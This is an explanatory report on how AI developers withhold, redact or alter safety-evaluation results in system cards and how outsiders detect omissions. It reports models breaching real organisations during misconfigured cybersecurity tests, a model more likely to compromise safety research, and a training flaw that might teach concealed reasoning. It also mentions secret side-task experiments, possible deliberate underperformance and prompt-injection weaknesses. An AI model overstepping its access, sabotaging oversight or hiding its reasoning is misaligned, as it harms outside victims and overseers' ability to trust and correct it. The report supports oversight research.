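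OpenAI's account of Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system comes fairly close, because readers can see what happened and how much human help the model had. These were tests of hacking ability rather than searches for jailbreaks, but the same format would suit both. OpenAI says it gave Astra the targets' source code, ordinary debugging tools and its highest-effort "Ultra" setting, and it explains what the supervising experts could and could not do. In the operating system, Astra found several unknown flaws and used one to gain higher privileges within 12 hours. For the browser, OpenAI reports the flawed first test as well as the later success.

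Readers cannot tell how often Astra's attacks would succeed. OpenAI refers to "several" evaluations and describes two successes, without saying whether Astra failed against other targets or how many times it tried these two. This matters because one way to reach the Critical threshold is to develop working attacks on "many" hardened systems, and two successes do not establish that. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical anyway, so disclosing any omitted failures would make its decision look more cautious.

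## When withholding results is justified

OpenAI described how Astra attacked a browser and an operating system but did not name either product. This omission is easy to defend because the names would direct attackers to software whose makers may not have fixed the flaws, and readers can judge Astra's hacking ability without them. OpenAI also left out the number of other targets and failed attempts. The same defence does not apply there, because those numbers would not help attackers. A good reason to withhold part of a test, such as its method or questions, may not justify withholding the score or the fact that the test took place.

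### Dangerous details, leaked questions and unfixed flaws

The argument about attackers has two premises: that a detail would give them something they could not easily find elsewhere, and that other readers lose little without it. Both hold for the examples that McCaslin and colleagues give, such as instructions for acquiring a chemical or biological weapon and little-known facts about particular pathogens. Developers can cut such details and still show what kind of task the model was given and how much detail it supplied. In an invented sample question about modifying a pathogen, McCaslin and colleagues black out the pathogen's name and the trait to be enhanced. They replace most of the model's answer with a note that four steps, about 600 words in all, are missing, and add that the question is of roughly average difficulty.

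This argument is harder to apply to scores. A would-be attacker might infer from a high virology score that the model is worth asking. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, calls this an "attention hazard". But companies already advertise their models' scientific ability, and once a model is on sale an attacker can try it. Anthropic wrote in its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", an alarming statement that contains nothing an attacker could use.

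Test questions raise a different problem, because later models may learn published answers in training and then score well from memory. This justifies keeping the questions private while the test is in use, but not hiding the score, the number of questions or the human comparison. A developer can also publish one sample question and drop it from the test. Once the developer retires the test, only questions with dangerous content need to stay private. As a partial alternative to secrecy, Anthropic says it keeps public alignment test sets out of its training data using canary strings, distinctive markers that let a developer find and remove the files, but this protects a test only if every developer does the same.

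If testers find a jailbreak, or a model finds a flaw in someone's software, publishing the method before there is a fix would expose users to attack. This argument depends on somebody working on a fix, so it justifies only a delay. The Forum suggests sharing a specific weakness in a model only with those who need to know until the developer has fixed it, or until a set time has passed, "e.g., 12 months". OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 came out less than eleven weeks after the Astra card, so a finding held back for a year may be published when few people still use the model.

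Whether to withhold the finding itself is harder to decide than whether to withhold the method. Disclosing that three serious jailbreaks remain unfixed would encourage attackers to look for them, but a hospital or a government needs to know this before adopting the model. A company that considers the disclosure too dangerous can postpone the launch instead.

### Trade secrets and minor tests

A company may reasonably keep something secret if competitors could use it and the public would gain less from it than the company would lose. Training data, fine-tuning methods and the code of a scaffold often meet this test. A score does not, because no rival can copy a model from its result on a virology test. A bad score may well cost the company sales, but only because buyers have learned something true about the product. (Laws that require safety reports have their own rules on redacting trade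 secrets.)

Experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum disagreed on whether to publish elicitation methods. Readers need them to interpret a low score, but competitors might learn from them. The Forum's compromise is to publish an outline of the effort, such as the number of hours spent or the fact that the model had tools, and to share the details only with trusted readers.

Writing up every minor test takes staff time that could be spent on testing, and trivial results make a card harder to read. This would justify leaving a test out only if even a brief mention took a lot of work. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample entries for their own standard and found that they could meet many of its 28 criteria in a few sentences. If a test matters little to the safety assessment, a developer can largely satisfy their criterion on interpreting its scores by saying so. The work of reporting therefore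 justifies cutting a minor test to one line in a table with no discussion, but not omitting it. Developers can leave out debugging runs, which no reader would expect to see.

| Reason | What it can justify withholding | What it leaves public | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help to attackers | Protocols, pathogen names, the wording of jailbreaks | Score, threshold decision, existence of the test | When the detail is no longer dangerous |
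| Leaks into training data | Questions and answers | Score, format, number of questions, a sample | When the developer retires the test |
| Unfixed vulnerability | The method and, for a short time, the finding | Existence of the test | When a fix or a deadline arrives |
| Trade secrets | Training data, scaffold code | Score, effort spent, tools allowed | When competitors could no longer use it |
| Cost of reporting | Discussion of the result | Name of the test and its score | Never |

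Almost every reason for withholding results justifies keeping a test's content private, but not concealing that the test exists. In rare cases, the title alone might reveal a biological threat that few people have thought of, and the Forum considers even a general finding too sensitive if it confirms such a threat. The developer could still say that it ran one more biological test and is withholding the details, so that readers can count it.

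### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Forum's brief, published in March 2025, sorts the information from biological evaluations by who should see it:

| Tier | Readers | What falls in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Anyone | Research question, scientific domain, outline of methods, full methods and results for public benchmarks, participants' expertise, limitations, models tested\*, example tasks\*, method of analysis\*, main findings\* |
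| 2. Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors | In-depth methods, full accounts of who might cause harm and how\*, detailed interpretation of results\*, elicitation methods\* |
| 3. Private | The developer and others who must act on the information, such as evaluators or security agencies | Training data, private test sets, specific weaknesses of a model\* |

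The main findings in the public tier include the model's accuracy on private as well as public benchmarks, the scores of human participants, and the level of risk before and after safeguards. So under the industry's own default, keeping a benchmark's questions private doesn't justify withholding the score.

The asterisks weaken this default by marking information that a developer may move to another tier depending on the results. For example, if a test shows that a model has a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk, the Forum advises against naming the model publicly unless it is already available to the public. The brief does not ask developers to disclose such moves in the public report. A card that withholds an alarming result could therefore look the same as a card with nothing to withhold, which is selective disclosure even when the motive is good.

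Marking a result as withheld can reveal roughly what it was. If a developer redacts its virology score only when the score is high, readers can infer from the redaction that the score is high. To keep the score secret, the developer would have to decide before the test to redact it, even if it turns out to be low. Deciding in advance would also remove the temptation to find a reason for secrecy after a bad result.

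Some experts told the Forum that developers should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and could disclose less when they report that it has crossed a threshold. This is reasonable because outsiders often cannot tell a safe model from a badly tested one, so a reassuring claim needs evidence they can inspect. Evidence that a model failed at something is also usually of little use to an attacker. When a developer reports that a model is dangerous, readers need less supporting detail because they already know the main finding.

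### Third-party attestation

When evidence has to stay private, an outside body can read it and state in the card what it found. In McCaslin and colleagues' scoring, a developer loses no credit for omitting a sensitive detail if the developer confirms that it gave that detail to an independent party, and that party supplies a statement about it. For example, a government institute might state that it read all 40 questions in an evaluation and the model's answers, that the published score is correct, and that the questions test the skill the card describes.

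The statement should also cover the conditions of the review, including what the body saw, how long it had, and whether the developer could edit or block its words. Anthropic and OpenAI have both kept a right of veto or approval over reviews by METR. A developer's own report of outside work is weaker than an attestation. In the summary of its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that METR's external testing "was consistent with this conclusion" about AI research, but does not explain in that sentence what METR saw.

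In an attestation, an outside body compares the public claims with the hidden evidence but adds no evidence of its own. If the developer's test used weak elicitation, the outside body can object but cannot say what a better test would have shown. Qualified reviewers are also scarce, and many have worked with the companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues, who want confidential review of safety papers at a leading machine-learning conference, would restrict the panel to unaffiliated academics and staff of government institutes. Panellists would serve three-year terms and stand aside from any case involving someone they had collaborated with in the previous five years. The pilot would handle at most five papers per conference.

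### The redacted report on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026) assesses whether Claude Mythos Preview might take harmful actions on its own initiative. Anthropic judged the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It removed some text from the public version, either because the text would have increased the risk of misuse or because it would have revealed commercially sensitive information to a degree that the public benefit did not justify.

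The report contains twelve redaction notes before its closing discussion of future models. Eleven cite intellectual property and one cites public safety. They appear in passages on training, the model's ability to reason without showing it, monitoring and security. Anthropic left several unflattering findings in the public text. For example, a technical error in one stage of training let the scoring software see the model's private reasoning in about 8% of episodes. This might have taught the model to conceal its thoughts.

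In each redaction note, Anthropic states only that "some content" is missing, so readers cannot tell whether it cut a phrase or several pages. McCaslin and colleagues, by contrast, give the approximate length of two of the cuts in their sample answer. One of Anthropic's notes also looks mislabeled. Anthropic explains that it left details of certain weaknesses in its monitoring out of the public text so that they would not reach future models through search or training data. That is a good reason, but in the only redaction note in the passage, Anthropic cites intellectual property instead.

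Anthropic gave the full text to its internal Stress-Testing Team and to technical employees more broadly. It said it would later share the text with some outside reviewers and ask everyone who read it to comment on the redactions. No outside review of the full text appears to have been published. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers Anthropic's February report, not Mythos Preview. It found that the February report did not adequately support its own conclusion, which shows that an outside reviewer with access to private material may still publish an unfavorable verdict.

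An outside body, METR, read the full sabotage risk report for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, including the redacted text. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers five redactions, four labelled as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR considered what kind of text Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the redactions were fairly balanced against the public interest, and whether the removed text was relevant to METR's own disagreements with the report.

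METR found that publishing any of the five redacted passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, and that the hidden text had not greatly influenced METR's conclusions. Its minor complaints were that one passage labelled as intellectual property contained none, though it was commercially sensitive, and that Anthropic could have published part of another with little harm to itself. METR had applied the same tests to Anthropic's pilot report on earlier models in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which it received both the redacted and the unredacted drafts.

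### Whether redaction is a cover for selection

One objection is that the developer chooses both what to withhold and what reason to give, while the people most likely to complain cannot see the withheld material. A reason such as "intellectual property" is broad enough to cover an embarrassing result. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that key sections of the Mythos Preview risk report remain redacted and that outsiders cannot reproduce its safety claims, even though they know of no disclosure regime that is more cooperative.

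Developers can mark redactions and let outsiders review them, which is the usual reply to the concern that redactions hide damaging results. The Opus 4.6 case supports this reply, since METR found no damaging result behind the five redactions. But Anthropic volunteered for that review, and a company with something to hide probably would not.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose two further protections for their conference. Reviewers could rule that material an author calls sensitive should be public, and authors would have to weaken any claim whose evidence no outsider may inspect. Such evidence could appear as background but could not support the conclusion that a model is below a threshold. In system cards, this rule would remove most of the benefit of redacting too much, because the developer would lose the reassuring claim too. It would be hard on a developer with a real secret and no trusted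 body to show it to. For the most dangerous biological material, a government institute could often be that body.

None of this helps with evidence that was never in the draft. Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave each answer out of the report. Some of the answers mattered a little. An automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking failed to run on 4% of the tasks, although a basic human check found nothing more worrying in those. Anthropic also told METR that its experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could secretly complete a suspicious side task had methodological problems, and that the model probably performs worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more inclined to expect undetected faults in Anthropic's other experiments. The public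 learned of both problems through METR's review. Someone checking for selective disclosure therefore needs a list of every test the developer ran, as well as the full text of the report.

Outside review also remains optional in some cases. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not. Thezvi writes that he would at least request one next time if he were in the Trust's place.

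## How outsiders detect omitted or altered results

Outsiders almost never have a full list of the tests a developer ran, so they look for omissions by comparing the system card with other evidence. That evidence may be the developer's safety framework, an earlier card, a repeat of the same test, a saved copy of a web page, an outside evaluator's report or news of an accident.

### Checking a card against the developer's framework

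A reader can list the dangers that a company's safety framework covers and check whether the card reports tests and a threshold decision for each. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of 2025 models does this for eight companies. The institute found tests of the ability to automate AI research in the documents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but none in those of Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. xAI had tested Grok 4 on biology, chemistry and hacking, but the institute found no classification of the model under a safety framework.

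An empty cell means the company broke a promise only if its framework covers that area, and it doesn't show whether the company skipped the test or withheld the result. Some gaps cover only part of an area. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in "biological and chemical" risk, but almost all the tests the institute lists for it are about biology. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the institute recorded no chemical tests, in-house or by outsiders. These look like gaps in testing rather than hidden results.

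Outsiders can also learn of omitted results from a developer's description of its own process. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) writes that it generally tests several snapshots of a model and bases its decision partly on trends during training, but that the card's results come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. Readers therefore know that results from earlier snapshots exist and influenced the decision, though they can see few of them.

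Comparing a developer's published results with its framework is a weak check because frameworks usually name areas of risk rather than specific tests. A developer that ran six virology tests and published only the two most reassuring would pass. Some commitments also depend on the developer's judgement. Anthropic must publish a risk analysis if a new model is "significantly more capable" than every model it has already analysed, but Anthropic decides whether a model meets that standard. It did publish an analysis for Mythos 5.

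### Comparing successive cards

Comparing a new card with earlier ones shows which tests are missing, which metrics have changed and which scores have got worse. Readers could learn from such a comparison that Anthropic had dropped six computational biology tasks after Opus 4.6 crossed the lower threshold on all of them.

The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, systematically compared Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises the findings. The method requires no access to the models, which was useful because Anthropic had by then shut both down worldwide after an American export-control directive.

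The centre found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination (test questions in the training data). It also found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the best benchmark results because those results depended on internal software, proprietary methods, very large computing budgets or settings that customers cannot use.

Its most serious charge is that Anthropic reported three safety regressions quietly, under a reassuring headline. The UK AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model was also worse at resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material it reads) and at handling conversations about self-harm.

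The card's executive summary supports the charge in some cases but not others. Anthropic plainly admits the self-harm regression there. It also reports that Mythos 5 scored between its two predecessors, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on prompt-injection tests in coding and computer use, so whether this result counts as a regression depends on which model it is compared with. The charge is stronger for the sevenfold increase, which the summary's paragraph on alignment does not mention. That paragraph describes Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview. In the text of its launch post, Anthropic compares the model's level of misbehaviour only with Opus 4.8 and calls it "low", leaving out both unfavourable comparisons.

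A sevenfold increase could mean a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%, and Simula's summary gives no rates. The centre also says that Anthropic disclosed more about contamination and competitors' results than OpenAI or Google, and that OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 contain comparable regressions. Comparing successive cards puts companies that once disclosed a lot at a disadvantage, because a company that never reported contamination cannot be caught dropping it. The comparison also doesn't work for new tests, which have no earlier results.

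### Re-running a test

Outsiders can sometimes run the same test on the released model. The best-known case involves FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. When OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that every model then available scored below 2%. BusinessGhana quotes him as saying that o3 could exceed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a lot of computation on each question. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Two days later, Epoch published its own result of about 10%, according to Crouse (2025) in *OpenAI’s o3*.

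Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible explanations for the gap between OpenAI's score for o3 and Epoch's. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold or more computation, or the gap may come from the questions, since OpenAI used an earlier set of 180 and Epoch a later set of 290. The difference in questions probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 questions means 45 correct answers. If the later set included all the older questions and o3 failed every new one, it would still score 45 out of 290, or about 16%, which is higher than the score Epoch measured.

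The model had also changed. Candid.Technology reports that Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised the released o3 for cost and everyday usefulness. ARC Prize found a similar drop in performance between the December preview and the released model on its own puzzles, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

OpenAI's figure was therefore probably accurate, and Chen stated the condition attached to it. OpenAI had also given a lower score in December that matched Epoch's later result. But the 25% was for a system that customers could not buy, and only an outsider's test showed how far the product fell short of it.

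Epoch was not a fully independent tester, because OpenAI had commissioned and paid for 300 of the FrontierMath problems and has exclusive access to a subset. Epoch admits in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had not explained this relationship clearly enough. Fortune (2025) covered the lapse as part of "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". Epoch still published a result that was awkward for OpenAI.

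Re-running evaluations works much less well for dangerous-capability tests, because outsiders seldom have the questions or a version of the model that will answer them. Outsiders can therefore conclude little from a low score, but a score higher than the developer's would show that the developer had underestimated the model or published a weaker result.

### Comparing archived copies

Developers can edit web pages without telling anyone, but the Internet Archive saves dated copies. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) used these copies to track OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and the following day. OpenAI published the post soon after 2 p.m., withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon with different numbers.

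| Score | First copy, 2:23 p.m. | Copies from about 5:20 p.m. | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

Several changes made Astra look better. In the first copy, Sol made errors about 2.9 times as often as Astra, and in the later one about 4.7 times as often. But another change doubled Sol's score on ExploitBench, which narrowed Astra's lead, and two Anthropic models' scores on a medical test rose by nearly two points. OpenAI said the fixes were meant to give its best estimate of the performance users would get, and that most evaluations vary by a few points. It was reconsidering the 11.5% score because customers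 could not buy the reasoning level that produced it.

Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, which works on evaluation, told Forlini that such changes are common because test settings are still shifting in the last days before a launch. He wants companies to report what they changed. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that a company can quickly re-run tests under different conditions that help its marketing. They also complained that OpenAI's system card does not give the number of questions in the hallucination test. The difference between 4.2% and 2% would be about two errors on a 100-question test, which could be luck, but 220 errors on a 10,000-question test.

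System cards change too, as a comparison of Google's April and May cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows. In the first version of the Fable 5 card, on 9 June 2026, Anthropic described a safeguard that made the model less effective at helping people develop competing models, and added that it "will not be visible to the user". Two days later the company changed the safeguard so that such requests go to an older Opus model and users of its apps are told, and it rewrote the description to match. Anthropic recorded the edit in the card's changelog without mentioning that the first safeguard was hidden from users. It also recorded that it had removed a footnote about the model's alignment under the old safeguard, but did not reproduce the text, so readers need a saved copy to see it.

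Archives save pages only at intervals. The Archive has no copy of the Astra post between 3:11 p.m. and about 5:17 p.m., so it would not show any change that OpenAI made and reversed in those two hours. Archives also miss edits made before publication. Forlini knew that Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 had risen from 98.6% to 99.99% only because OpenAI had sent journalists an embargoed draft.

### Reading outside evaluators' own reports

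Readers can check a developer's summary of an outside test only if the tester has published its own report. In April 2026, one day after releasing the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, which studies AI welfare, to match the latest version of that group's report. Anthropic did not explain in the changelog what was wrong, and may have worked from an earlier draft.

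The value of this check depends on who controls publication, and METR's reviews are subject to a company's veto or approval. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that covers the evaluator's independence. SecureBio, which helped write it, has published how it applies the standard to its own biological tests:

- SecureBio chooses the methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports.
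- The developer sees a report before publication and can point out confidential business information for redaction. It cannot have results redacted to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings.
- If SecureBio redacts something, it states whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.
- It asks for versions of the model without safety filters or safety fine-tuning, discloses which versions it received, and says so if its access was inadequate.
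- It never accepts funding that depends on the results, and it discloses whether it was paid.

SecureBio also goes beyond AEF-1 in its own practices. It publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that nobody takes its findings out of context, and it corrects published errors. It keeps some questions private and checks whether models do unusually well on the others, which would suggest a leak.

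These rules leave evaluators some discretion. SecureBio publishes its own report where it considers public disclosure appropriate, so the absence of a report does not prove that a developer blocked one. The standard applies only to evaluators that adopt it, and a developer can hire others. An evaluator can contradict the developer about tests the evaluator ran, but it knows little about those the developer ran alone.

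### Incidents and press reports

Some evaluations become public because they go wrong, and the outsiders affected may learn of the result before the developer does. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

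Other companies took months to disclose breaches. On 30 July, Anthropic revealed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Google confirmed in September, after press reports, that a breach had occurred during a test in May.

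Anthropic published the card for Mythos 5 in June, after the first breaches but before they were disclosed. If Anthropic already knew about the breaches, the card left out important evidence. If it found them only in July, it had nothing to disclose in June, although its monitoring had missed a serious event for months. The date of discovery therefore matters more than the date of the event, and an incident report that gives only the date of the event doesn't show whether the card withheld evidence.

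In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explains that it had raised its alignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" because recent disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

This method detects only tests that harm an outsider or that somebody talks about. If a model gives alarming answers to virology questions inside a laboratory, there is no victim to report it, as there would be if it had broken into an outsider's computers.

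### Scoring many companies at once

Scoring many developers on the same questions shows whether an omission is unusual. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rates companies on 100 indicators covering the resources that went into a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. One indicator is whether the developer tests for risks before release and publishes the results at the same time. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. They asked each to submit a report on its practices and compiled the information themselves for six, including Anthropic and xAI, partly with AI search agents whose findings they checked by hand. Companies could then respond.

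Companies in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored about 41 out of 100 on average, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall may come from new indicators and newly added companies. The index lists year-on-year changes for six companies, and all six scored lower, with drops ranging from 2 points for Amazon to 37 for Mistral, but the change of indicators affects those comparisons too. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions.

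Only five of the index's 100 indicators are in its risks group. A developer could satisfy all five and still leave out its worst result, because the index measures whether developers published risk evaluations, not whether they published all of them.

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) automated the scoring of model documentation. Their software searches public sources for each topic, and three language models vote on whether the documentation is detailed, superficial or absent. Safety evaluation and critical risks make up 45% of the total score. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. The largest gap was in the documentation of tests for deception, where the 50 models together lost 148 of a possible 200 points.

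The Atlas gave xAI about 80%, while the Index gave it 14 out of 100 in the same year. The Index gives much more weight to training data, computing power and how people use a model, while the Atlas mainly measures whether a topic appears in public documents. Neither figure alone shows whether xAI left out an important safety result.

A third system checks individual scores rather than companies. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a monitoring tool that collects about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For each combination of model, benchmark and metric, the tool checks whether the record includes the settings needed to repeat the test, which are at least the temperature (how random the model's answers are) and the maximum answer length. At least one required setting was missing for 96.5% of these combinations. For 180 pairs of model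 and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outsider, the outsiders' records included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' included none.

The tool draws on leaderboards, evaluation software and community contributions, so it may miss a setting that a developer states only in a long PDF. Even so, the figures show why so few people can re-run a developer's test. They also show how rarely anyone tries, since 98.2% of the pairs had results from only one party.

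### False alarms

Where Reuel and colleagues could compare results from several organisations, the scores in 94 of 181 groups differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold. Such discrepancies are common, and most of them probably come from different evaluation settings. The tool does not account for chance variation.

Suppose that 5% of cards conceal an important result. Suppose also that a comparison produces a discrepancy for 80% of those cards and for 50% of the honest ones. The share of discrepancies that come from a card with something to hide is then

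(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 8%

If matching the settings reduced the honest discrepancies to 10%, the share of accusations that are correct would rise to about 30%. Matching settings therefore helps more than collecting more discrepancies, though most accusations would still be wrong.

Outside testers can also make mistakes. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grading software had marked correct answers to one FrontierMath problem wrong for five model configurations. In June, it released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. When Epoch tested Grok 4 on the hardest tier in July 2025, network failures affected 8 of the 48 questions and generally counted as wrong answers. Grok 4 answered one question correctly, for a score of 2%. It would have scored 19% if it had also answered those eight correctly. Epoch disclosed these errors, so readers could allow for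 them.

Loose wording also produces false alarms. In April, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Mythos Preview "very low". In the executive summary of the June card, it called the risk "low", which looks like an unannounced increase, but later in the same card it called the risk "very low" again.

Asking the developer before publishing would settle many of these cases, and might have spared the researchers who criticised OpenAI's Pro models their correction.

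### Tests that nobody outside knows about

Suppose a developer builds a new test of whether its model can help design a toxin, first runs it a month before launch, and leaves the result out of the system card because it is unfavorable. The framework covers chemical weapons, but other published tests already satisfy it. No earlier card mentions the new test, no outsider has the questions, and no archived page ever contained the score. The outside evaluators ran only their own tests, and the experiment harmed nobody. The developer would still get full marks for publishing risk evaluations.

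None of the methods above can detect a missing result that has left no public trace. An employee could reveal the test, or a court or regulator could demand the records, but someone who reads only published documents would have no reason to ask about it.

A dated plan filed before testing would leave a record that could help outsiders detect omitted or altered results. Reuel and colleagues' tool has a field for a link to such a plan, but it was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

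## Proposals to standardise reports and register planned evaluations

Outsiders would find omissions more easily if developers described every test in the same detail and listed their tests before running them. A reporting standard sets out what developers should report about each test in a system card. An evaluation register is a dated list of planned tests, which readers can later compare with the card.

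### The STREAM standard

The most detailed reporting standard for dangerous-capability tests is STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six categories. This first version, which they plan to revise, is limited to benchmarks of chemical and biological ability, so it doesn't fully cover red-teaming or studies in which people attempt tasks with a model's help.

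| Category | Criteria | Example of what a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which kind of attacker and weapon the test concerns |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions the test has and who wrote the answer key |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version the developer tested and with which safeguards |
| Model performance | 3 | The average or maximum score, with a measure of uncertainty |
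| Baseline performance | 5 | How well human experts did and how the developer recruited them |
| Results interpretation | 5 | How long staff had to consider the results before release |

Some criteria are alternatives. For example, three apply only if people grade the answers, and three others only if a model does. For a multiple-choice test with a human comparison, 20 criteria apply.

For each criterion, a report gets half a point for meeting the minimum requirement, one point if it also meets all or most of the further requirements, and nothing if it misses the minimum. For the criterion on uncertainty, the minimum is a confidence interval or a similar measure, and a full point also requires the number of runs, so a developer that gives only the number of runs gets nothing. McCaslin and colleagues award half points to recognise effort, but consider a report insufficient for independent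 scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion.

The details have to be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the paper that introduced the benchmark.

Several criteria make it harder to omit information unnoticed. A developer must either report results under other test conditions, such as different safeguards or tools, or state that it ran no such tests. It must also report notable disagreements among its staff about the results, or state that there were none. To hide either, a developer would have to make a false statement, which is much riskier than staying silent.

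### Three reports from 2025

Reed and colleagues applied the standard to every chemical and biological benchmark in three reports: OpenAI's for o3 (16 April 2025), Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 (22 May) and Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro (27 June). All three were published before the standard, so they show what developers reported without it. The researchers judged the first five categories separately for each benchmark and the sixth once per report. For each criterion, they recorded the best mark earned by any benchmark in any report.

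At least one report fully met eight of the 23 criteria in this comparison, and at least one partly met another eight. No report met the remaining seven, even in part. Individual benchmarks met far fewer criteria than the reports did together. In the o3 report, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols but 8 of 22 for its long-form questions on biological threats. Anthropic's best-documented benchmark met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of 19. A developer could therefore improve its reporting a lot by copying the best existing example for each criterion.

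Reed and colleagues discuss three of the seven unmet criteria in detail:

- No report had an example question. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether the questions asked for facts or for plans. The Frontier Model Forum had already asked developers, in its March 2025 brief, to publish one question per benchmark with hazardous details removed.
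- No report fully described elicitation. Where the details are sensitive, Reed and colleagues suggest third-party attestation.
- No report specified which results would have changed its conclusion. OpenAI had internal thresholds, and Anthropic printed a threshold for each benchmark, but neither explained how the results would combine.

McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of the missing statement about conclusions. Before testing, a company tells the British and American government institutes that any three of five listed results would raise the model's risk level. One of the five is a score above the human experts' average on at least two benchmarks. OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra gives "indicative" thresholds for four biological tests. This is an improvement, but it does not commit the company to a rule for combining them.

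The comparison covers only three reports from a single season. Reed and colleagues chose them partly because they were unusually detailed, so the average report in the industry was probably less detailed. They also think reporting has become more detailed over time, so the counts may be out of date for newer cards.

Government bodies have issued similar advice. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian government for the AAIMES Network, an international network of public evaluation bodies, asks evaluators to state a test's purpose, method, model settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest. It also recommends "selective disclosure", meaning deliberately withholding dangerous details rather than misleading readers. It points to a report template from the US Centre for AI Standards and Innovation but warns that overly rigid approaches may encourage gaming.

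### Stating assumptions and claims

STREAM asks for details of each test. Two other proposals concentrate on the argument that leads from the tests to a conclusion about safety.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that a low score is evidence of safety only if certain assumptions hold. For a model that already exists, they list three:

- The developer has considered every way in which the model could cause serious harm.
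- A model that fails the test could not do the dangerous task itself.
- The testers have brought out the model's full ability.

Barnett and Thiergart list seven more assumptions for predicting what future models will do. One is that a warning sign appears long enough before the dangerous ability for testers to notice it. Google relied on a similar assumption when it inferred from tests of Gemini 2.0 that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unlikely to reach a critical level. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to publish and justify such assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the justifications.

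They would also allow regulators to halt development if the list is missing or the justification is inadequate. They believe that nobody can currently justify some of the assumptions for models that act on their own. Such a model might cause harm in a way that no tester imagined, or underperform on purpose. Applied strictly, the rule could therefore stop most work on advanced AI. A milder version would let development continue but bar the developer from citing its tests as proof of safety.

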